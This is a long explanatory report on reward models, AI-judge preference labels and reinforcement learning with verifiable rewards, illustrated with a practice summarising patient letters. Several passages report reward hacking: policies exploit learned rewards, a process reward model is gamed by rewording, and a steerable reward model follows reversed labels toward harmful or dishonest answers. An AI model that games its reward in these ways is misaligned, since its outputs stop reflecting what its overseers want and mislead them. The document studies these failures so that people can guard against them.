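The practice could instead give the reward model examples of what its doctors prefer. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to read example comparisons before it scores a new response. Changing the examples changes the standard the model scores by, without further training.

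This model produces a score and a measure of confidence for each response. The difference between two scores gives the predicted preference, as in the Bradley–Terry model. During training, a penalty pulls the prediction towards 50% and weakens as the number of examples grows. With the team's penalty setting, the ideal prediction for the preferred response is 92% after one example and 99.4% after sixteen, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing it towards 100%.

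The new method's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model trained on the same general preference data scored 70.2% with no examples, so the new method has no real advantage when the usual standard applies. It is useful when the standard changes, because it can follow a different preference from the examples it is given. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in those examples, the model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time, even when that meant favouring harmful or dishonest answers. A few careless labels could therefore mislead it.

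The team also used the model as the reward for training a small language model on mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The language model's score on a standard test rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% using the ordinary reward model and 50.4% using an exact check of the answers. A stronger penalty gave only 50.2%, so the advantage depends on setting the penalty correctly. The experiments didn't include summaries, but the practice could test whether the method works for them with 64 pairs, which a doctor could label in an afternoon.

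### What a benchmark score predicts

If the practice uses an existing reward model, it will probably start with a public ranking such as RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict results in use. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from the same language model, on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The benchmark score and the average result had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so the ranking is a useful guide for best-of-n.

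Benchmark scores are much less useful for reinforcement learning. In the PPO experiments, a very low score did signal a poor result, but among reward models that matched the policy's origins and prompts, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse policies after training. The RMGAP, RM-OPD and SteerRM results are also mostly benchmark accuracies, so they are weak evidence about the policies those reward models would produce.

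For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Even the basic parts of a recipe are worth testing. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained on the comparisons for two passes, despite the common advice to stop after one. For best-of-n, the practice could use the ranking to shortlist reward models, then have its doctors compare the summaries each one picks.

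## Can another AI model supply the preference labels?

If the doctors have no time to compare thousands of summaries, a second language model can do it for them. Labels and scores from a model are called AI feedback, and they make up much of the public preference data. GPT-4, for example, rated the responses in UltraFeedback.

### A judge in place of the doctor

In the simplest version, the judge answers "A" or "B" for each pair of summaries, and an ordinary reward model trains on the answers.

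The judge also gives each answer a probability, which can serve as a softer label. Many judges tend to favour whichever response comes first (or second), so developers often ask twice, swap the order, and average. Suppose the judge gives the summary that mentions the dizziness a 0.9 chance of being better when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. The label is then 0.8. If Δ is that summary's score minus the other's, the loss is

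loss = −0.8 ln σ(Δ) − 0.2 ln σ(−Δ)

This loss is lowest when the gap Δ is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With a plain label of "A", the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, no matter how unsure the judge was.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) made the approach well known with *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm. In the first stage, a language model used a principle to criticise and rewrite its own answers to provocative requests, and the team fine-tuned it on the rewrites. In the second stage, a language model compared pairs of answers using a randomly chosen principle each time, which produced about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness with no human labels. The team added about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets, and used it for reinforcement learning.

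Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. It was also less evasive. But policies trained for too long were over-optimised here too, and became preachy or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative requests.

*Constitutional AI* changed several things at once, so it couldn't show how AI labels compare with human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared the two more directly in *RLAIF*. They trained one set of policies with human labels and another with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model than the policies, and had people evaluate the outputs.

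| Task and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, wins against the starting policy | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue, wins against the starting policy | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of harmless answers | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the summaries directly, they preferred each policy about half the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that each summary comparison cost 6 cents with GPT-4, including a second call with the order swapped, and 67 cents with a paid annotator. Labeling 5,000 comparisons would then cost $300 with GPT-4, $3,350 with paid annotators, and much more with doctors.

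As a judge of summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels 78% of the time, compared with 63% for the smallest PaLM 2 model. When the order of the two summaries was swapped, the smallest model chose the same position again in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the large one.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned where the improvement comes from. In many experiments, researchers had fine-tuned a policy on a weaker model's answers and then used GPT-4 as the judge. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone often worked as well or better. A team with access to a strong judge should therefore first try fine-tuning on summaries the judge writes.

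### Scoring every summary as it is written

The judge can also score the policy's summaries during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues prompted their judge for a rating from 1 to 10 and used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as the reward. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.2, 8 a probability of 0.5 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 8.1.

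On the Reddit summaries, a policy trained directly on scores from a judge no larger than itself beat its starting point 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy whose reward model had trained on the same judge's labels. Direct scoring also avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date as the policy's summaries change. However, the judge still has blind spots, and the policy now trains directly on scores that reflect them.

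If the judge scores summaries directly, the number of calls also grows with training. GRPO on 5,000 letters with eight summaries each takes 40,000 judge calls per pass. Labelling 5,000 pairs takes 10,000 calls, after which a small reward model does the scoring.

### Pairs with a known winner

A judge's choice matters less when the two summaries come from sources of clearly different quality. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave the same model two versions of each prompt, one that encouraged the desired quality and one that encouraged its opposite, and labelled the response to the first version as better without checking. Policies trained with reward models built from these pairs did better than policies trained with a judge's labels in tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines.

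For the letters, one prompt could ask for a summary that includes every new symptom and the other for a brief, general summary. But the two summaries will also differ in length and perhaps in tone, and a reward model could learn to score either of those instead of whether the symptoms are included.

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting from a written criterion and checking that it explains the preference. The method, CAPS, takes a criterion such as "cite primary sources", uses a model to write requests where it might matter, and collects 20 responses to each request from a pool of models. One judge is given the criterion and scores how well each response meets it, from 1 to 10. A second judge scores overall quality without being given the criterion.

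The first of two filters then keeps or drops whole requests. It compares the average quality score of responses that scored above 7 on the criterion with the average for those that scored below 7, and keeps the request only if the difference is between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. A smaller difference suggests that the criterion hardly matters for that request, and a larger one suggests that the contrast is too easy or a statistical fluke.

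The second filter looks at individual pairs and calculates

attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the quality gap

Suppose the criterion is that a summary must state what the patient wants. One summary scores 9 on the criterion and 8 on quality, and another scores 4 and 6. The gaps are 5 and 2, so the ratio is 1 and CAPS keeps the pair. If the first summary had scored 8 and 9 and the second 6 and 4, the gaps would be 2 and 5 and the ratio 0.4. Something else, perhaps a wrong medicine, would probably account for most of the difference in quality. CAPS would drop this pair because its ratio is below 0.6.

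DPO then trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on 20,000 CAPS pairs gave better results on every general test than training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The gap was small on instruction following and large on creative writing, where CAPS raised the score from 59.0 to 74.5 and HelpSteer3 left it unchanged. The CAPS result still depends partly on human judgment, because the general criteria were extracted from HelpSteer3's human choices.

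The legal experiment is a cleaner test because its criteria came from about 2,000 provisions of Chinese law, with no human preferences. Training on 6,000 pairs raised the same model's score on PLawBench, a test of practical legal work, from 41.3 to 47.9. Training on pairs with randomly picked winners from the same pool of responses lowered it to 33.4. Using only the quality judge gave 42.5, and using only the criterion judge gave 44.1. A judge of general quality may easily miss that a fluent legal answer rests on the wrong statute.

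Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on answers from a 235-billion-parameter model slightly lowered its score on one instruction-following test, while CAPS raised the score from 25.7 to 35.0. So whether copying a larger model's answers works better than training on AI preferences probably depends on how good the starting model already is.

Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, and they used DeepSeek-V3.2 for both judges, so the two could share biases. Filtering for the medical version took 5.38 million judge calls, at an estimated $1,600 to $1,900, to produce 2,000 pairs. That is 80 to 95 cents per pair, which is more than Lee and colleagues' estimate for a human comparison of summaries but far less than a doctor would charge.

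### A model that grades itself

The judge and the policy can even be the same model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses, built from human rankings. The model then wrote new prompts, produced four responses to each and graded them out of five. The highest- and lowest-graded responses formed a preference pair for DPO, and the improved model repeated the process.

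Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as evaluated by a GPT-4 model, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of this and 20.4% after two. Its own judgments also improved slightly, with agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7%, even though the later rounds added no human labels.

Over the same rounds, the average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Model evaluators at the time tended to score long answers higher, so some of the gain may be due to length. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, which isn't surprising, since a model that misses an error when writing an answer may well miss it again when grading.

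### Where people enter a 40-million-pair dataset

AI labels are cheap enough to collect by the million. The most informative study of whether such volume helps is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, with labels of very mixed quality, and tried to identify the reliable ones.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and built up about one million pairs. Human annotators checked a small part of the data (the gold set), and language models labelled the rest (the silver set). Each round had three steps.

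1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, a search found similar pairs in the unchecked pool. A pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight. A correct one brought in 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the reward model gave to the right answer. That means four new pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.
3. A group of language models labelled the new pairs by repeated voting. Their prompt included similar gold pairs as examples of how people had judged such cases.

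The human labels therefore did two jobs. They showed where the reward model was weak, and they served as worked examples for the judges.

The annotators had far more help than a typical crowdworker. For each pair, a language model supplied the task type, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have code run before deciding whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves.

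The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human work. A pair stayed if its existing label matched the preference of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, the judges decided, again with gold examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. About 5 million pairs were kept without any new labelling because their labels matched the preferences of this model and of either the judges or the best reward model.

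An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million remaining pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the 14 million rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, so the original labels on many of those pairs were probably backwards.

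Adding more data did very little by itself. In tests on an earlier version of the mixture, which had 16 million pairs, a model trained with 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not beat the model trained on only the small starting set. Training on about 290,000 of the curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, was enough to beat the previous best open model.

Another test compared ways of checking the same kind of data during the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar examples that people had checked raised the score 0.9 points above the result from their unaided labels.

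Human labels don't always beat AI labels, however. In a separate test, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, but this gain may not be real, since the three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the extra information about each pair, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search and other tools. Doctors who label in a hurry without access to the patient's record might add little that an AI judge couldn't.

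These scores come from benchmarks, which have the weaknesses already described, and the judges were models from 2025 or earlier. A stronger judge might do better unaided.

### Errors that repeat

Human labels are noisy, but a reward model can average out much of the noise. An AI judge's mistakes are more consistent, so the reward model learns them.

Suppose that in a tenth of the practice's pairs, one summary states that the date the dizziness began is missing from the letter, and the other includes an invented date. The doctors are tired and mislabel a random quarter of all pairs. An AI judge always chooses the summary with the invented date but gets every other pair right, so 90% of its labels are correct, compared with 75% of the doctors'.

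On the pairs with the invented date, the doctors prefer the honest summary in three quarters of their labels, so training on those labels with the Bradley–Terry loss would score it about ln 3, or 1.1 points, higher. The judge always picks the summary with the invented date, so the reward model learns to score invented dates higher, and reinforcement learning produces more of them. More labels from the same judge would only reinforce this error.

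Real human errors are less random than this. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for instance, tended to favor answers with broken links. But people's habits vary, and some cancel out. Asking one AI judge five times removes only the part of its error that changes from one answer to the next, and asking several models helps only where their biases differ.

One consistent bias is towards a judge's own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own news summaries above those of other models and of people, even where human evaluators saw no difference in quality. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text, the bias grew as recognition improved. If one model writes all of the practice's summaries, this bias matters less when the judge compares two of them, but it could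 still reward a policy for sounding more like the judge, so a judge from a different model family is safer.

A judge also has to be competent at the task, but even that isn't always enough. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions. With the standard prompt it failed in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes because the wrong answers it was grading misled it on problems it could solve. When it first solved each problem separately and used its solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the fix takes little extra work and can be adapted to the letters by having the judge list the important facts in a letter before it sees any summary.

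### Judging research proposals

Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but they still struggle as judges on at least one hard task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Every other model's score was within the range that guessing could produce.

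The labels came from ten researchers, who scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in answer to 45 research questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements they felt strongly confident about. The benchmark also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, so the 77% applies only to fairly clear cases.

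Some of the models' errors were consistent. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on that question 42% of the time. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. On the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' predictions by up to 25 points.

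Examples were less useful than in the Skywork study. Seeing researchers' past judgements improved some models but not others, and the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of models is unreliable. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web. The objection is fair, although a model that labels thousands of pairs for training would rarely have more to work with.

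Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement on a particular task. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human experts, partly because Fable 5 did better on proposals that answered different questions. A summary of a patient's letter is much easier to judge than a research proposal, but the practice would have to measure how much easier.

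### What the doctors still have to do

Someone still has to write the guidance, and wherever it leaves a question open, the judge model's defaults will determine thousands of labels. The doctors can find most of these gaps by labelling a few dozen pairs themselves and discussing the ones they disagree on.

They also need a test set that the judge never sees as examples. Two doctors could each label the same 200 pairs without seeing the other's choices. If the judge agrees with one of them 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, which is enough to rule out a bad judge but not to choose between two good ones. The benchmark for that 80% is how often the doctors agree with each other. The test set should keep the pairs they found difficult, because a test made only of clear cases will overstate the judge's accuracy.

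The overall agreement rate can hide the invented dates, which affect only one pair in ten. The doctors should therefore read the disagreements one by one and look for a pattern. They should also audit new summaries from the policy after training, because reinforcement learning will have increased the number of mistakes that the judge's labels favour. If the doctors find a pattern, they can rewrite the guidance and have the judge relabel all 5,000 pairs for about $300 at Lee and colleagues' 2023 price.

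## When can an automatic check replace human preferences?

Some of the tasks the practice gives its language model have a right answer. For example, the patient who has been dizzy wants to move her appointment on the 14th. If the model has to state which appointment she wants to move, a program can compare its answer with "14th", so neither a doctor nor a judge model has to choose between responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy with such checks. It replaces the reward model with a checker, which is whatever decides whether an answer is right.

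### Two right answers out of eight

Training repeats four steps for each prompt.

1. The developer supplies a prompt with a known answer or a test. Here it is the letter, the question about the appointment and the answer "14th".
2. The policy writes a group of responses, say eight. Each one can include some reasoning before the final answer.
3. The checker finds the final answer in each response and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
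4. An update makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

With GRPO, the size of the update depends on each response's advantage over its group. If two of the eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

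| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because their rewards are equal, so the training data needs prompts of suitable difficulty for the policy. If the policy gets a prompt right 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 50% the figure is 99%, and at 95% it is 34%. A prompt also becomes less useful as the policy improves and gets it right almost every time.

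One remedy, used by the GRPO variant DAPO, is to discard the uninformative groups and sample more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that DAPO needed roughly three to six times as many responses per batch as other algorithms. Choosing suitable prompts beforehand takes less compute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that, for the same total number of sampled responses, prompts of medium difficulty gave the best average on five mathematics tests in all three model settings.

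A practice with an answer key could also fine-tune the model to copy worked answers, but someone would have to write out the reasoning, whereas RLVR needs only the final answer. Copying also trains the model to continue only from correct text, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) calls this problem exposure bias. RLVR largely avoids it because the model trains on its own responses.

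### Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Researchers had trained language models on checked mathematics answers before, but *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR and made the method one stage in training a general assistant. The team started with models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then trained them using PPO with the usual KL penalty. The 29,946 prompts included 7,473 school word problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program could check. A correct response earned a reward of 10, and any other earned 0.

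| Test | 8B, before | 8B, after | 70B, before | 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Checkable instructions | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of 12 tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

These gains are small and mostly on the three tests that the training prompts targeted. Policies still over-optimised with a weak KL penalty, moving further from the starting model and usually scoring lower on average across all the tests. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made the results noisier and didn't help. But PPO worked best when its value model started as a copy of a reward model, so even this recipe benefited somewhat from preference data.

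*DeepSeek-R1* reported a much larger effect two months later. Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. It earned one reward for a right answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, with 16 responses per question, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work without having been given examples of this.

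Response length is one likely reason R1-Zero gained so much more than Tulu 3, though the two projects differ in too many ways to say exactly why. Tulu 3 capped responses at 2,048 tokens. R1-Zero allowed 32,768 and later 65,536, enough for a response to try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

DeepSeek's team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because policies had learned to exploit them in large runs and retraining them took a lot of compute. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, since neither of its rewards depended on readability. For the final R1 model, the team first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples. It then added a reward for the share of words in the right language, though this reward slightly lowered performance.

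R1 also needed reward models for requests with no checkable answer. The team trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had labelled, and one for safety on 106,000 responses marked safe or unsafe. The team used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage, because the policy began to exploit them when training went on longer.

### What a program can check

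For code, the checker runs the program against tests and gives a reward if it passes. R1's training prompts included 17,000 programming-contest questions and 8,000 bugs from real projects, along with 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems.

The R1 team left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether one is correct. Writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean solves much of this problem, because a program can then check every step. The developer needs no reference proof, only a formal statement of what to prove. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that Lean can't check whether that statement matches the intended problem.

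Instruction-following constraints are easier to produce in bulk. The Tulu 3 team took ordinary instructions, added constraints from a fixed list, and wrote one checking function for each type of constraint. A two-sentence limit on the practice's summaries could be checked this way, but "Thank you for your letter. It was interesting" would also pass. Because the policy can satisfy a constraint without doing the job, a constraint check needs to be combined with another reward.

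Gupta and Joshi describe developers extending RLVR to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where checking depends on rubrics and judge models. The practice's summaries fall into this group. A program that searched each summary for the word "dizziness" would reject one that said "light-headed", a weakness it would share with ROUGE, and such errors affect what the policy learns.

### The data that remains

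RLVR doesn't need preference labels, but it still needs suitable prompts, answers or tests, and a policy that sometimes succeeds. People have often already produced the answers for other purposes. For example, teachers wrote the exam questions, and the practice's booking system records which appointment each patient moved. If those records are accurate, the practice could have thousands of answers without asking a doctor to label anything.

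Good tests for code take more work. For R1, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites that don't publish their full test cases. A language model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The team threw out any test that a known correct solution failed, then kept those that exposed faults in known wrong solutions. The method therefore relied on many human-written programs, both correct and incorrect.

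The starting model also matters. In the Tulu 3 experiments, a weaker starting model eventually reached the same reward as a stronger one on the training problems, but it had to change more during training and usually did worse on the test problems.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few prompts are enough by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of one problem (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*). Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

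Although the training used only one problem, the policy wrote 1,024 responses to it at every step, for up to 2,000 steps. After well over a thousand steps, its responses to the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its responses to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

Another problem that worked well was about the wind pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it and struggled only with the last step, the cube root of 2,048. The dataset gave the answer as 12.8, although 12.7 is closer. Training on this one problem, with its slightly wrong answer, raised the MATH500 score to 72.8%.

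Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. At first, only 60% of the model's responses put the final answer in the required box, and about 40% ended in repetition. When the team rewarded any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, training on the sail problem raised the score to 65.4%, about four fifths of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Including the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt, with no training, gave a score of 59.0%.

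The result also depends on the model. The table shows MATH500 scores for three starting models.

| Starting model | Before | One problem (sail) | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, not specialised in mathematics | 3.2% | 43.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.2% |

The general Qwen model clearly did better with more problems, reaching 53.0% with 16. The Llama model gained little either way. Wang and colleagues chose the sail problem after a training run on all 1,209 problems, so finding it required the full dataset, though many other problems in the set worked nearly as well. Even a problem with a wrong answer that the policy almost never produced raised the score by 18 points, which is as puzzling as the gains some models make from random rewards.

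These experiments are good evidence that very little feedback can bring out abilities a pretrained model already has. They aren't evidence that the practice could train its model on one letter, because the Qwen model had already seen a great deal of mathematics, and its most common fault was one that training on any single problem could correct. If the practice's model misreads dates in some letters and confuses two medicines in others, it needs examples of both errors.

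### Scoring an answer without a key

An answer key covers only the training prompts. When a new letter arrives, nobody has yet recorded which appointment the patient wants to move, so the checker can't score the responses to it. A reward model trained on checked answers can still be used to choose among 16 responses.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used an automatic check instead of human preferences for school mathematics. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The team marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone and trained a second model to predict the mark. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and chose the one the second model scored highest. This way, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter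 model.

Researchers now call this an outcome reward model. It is task-specific and needs no preference pairs. If p is its predicted chance that a response is right, the usual loss is −ln p for a right response and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the response is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this prediction can be interpreted on its own, so the practice could use it to pick out the day's least reliable answers for a person to check.

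An outcome label can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, so a process reward model scores each step. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems. The resulting model picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human step labels with extra sampling. From each step of a solution, a language model finishes the problem several times, and the step's score depends on how many of the final answers are right. If six of eight continuations from step 3 succeed but only one of eight from step 4 does, step 4 probably contains the mistake. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution takes 80, but the only human input is the correct final answer.

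Process reward models seem safer for choosing between responses than for long reinforcement learning runs. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a policy that lost 43% of its apparent gain in step-level reward once its responses were reworded, so it had partly learned a style that scored well. In another case, training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a process reward model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. About a fifth of the labels in the 800,000-step dataset may also be wrong.

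### New abilities or better odds?

A policy whose test score doubles may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is right. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its expected score on that problem is 1% at pass@1 and 92% at pass@256.

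The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1%. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers it on the harder one to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

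| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss came later. In tests of other models on mathematics, code and problems with images, trained models also did better with few attempts per problem (small k), while base models matched or overtook them with many. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

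Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The team read the base model's reasoning on the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Making the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model, didn't close the gap. Adding a KL penalty made pass@128 much lower, though it might be expected to preserve variety.

Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning, known as distillation, did raise pass@k at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike current RLVR, can add reasoning patterns. But the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been through a long RLVR run, so its reasoning patterns may have come from RLVR.

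The most direct reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), follows individual problems instead of the total. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number became unsolvable, which hid the gain. When the researchers restricted updates to the hardest prompts, those with 0 of 8 attempts correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The policy learns nothing from a prompt while every attempt is wrong, but a later attempt may succeed and give it something to learn from.

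This shows that a falling total doesn't rule out new abilities. It doesn't quite show that training created an ability from nothing, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In principle, a language model gives almost every token sequence some tiny probability, including the correct solution to a problem it will never solve in practice. So whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets.

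*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the distinction breaks down when a problem has many steps. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. The solution is then new to anyone using the model, even though the base model could already do each step.

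Longer training may also matter. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and left open whether much more training would change the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that, in a project called ProRL, the model's abilities kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others.

Studies of models' internal workings haven't resolved the dispute. The study of prompt difficulty also identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning, which were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. These findings are compatible, since a model could develop new features while keeping its old representation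 of arithmetic errors.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the outcome of training depends on how close the task is to the limit of what the base model can do, which is probably the best current account. Training mostly improves reliability on tasks where the model already succeeds, and it may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond the model's ability.

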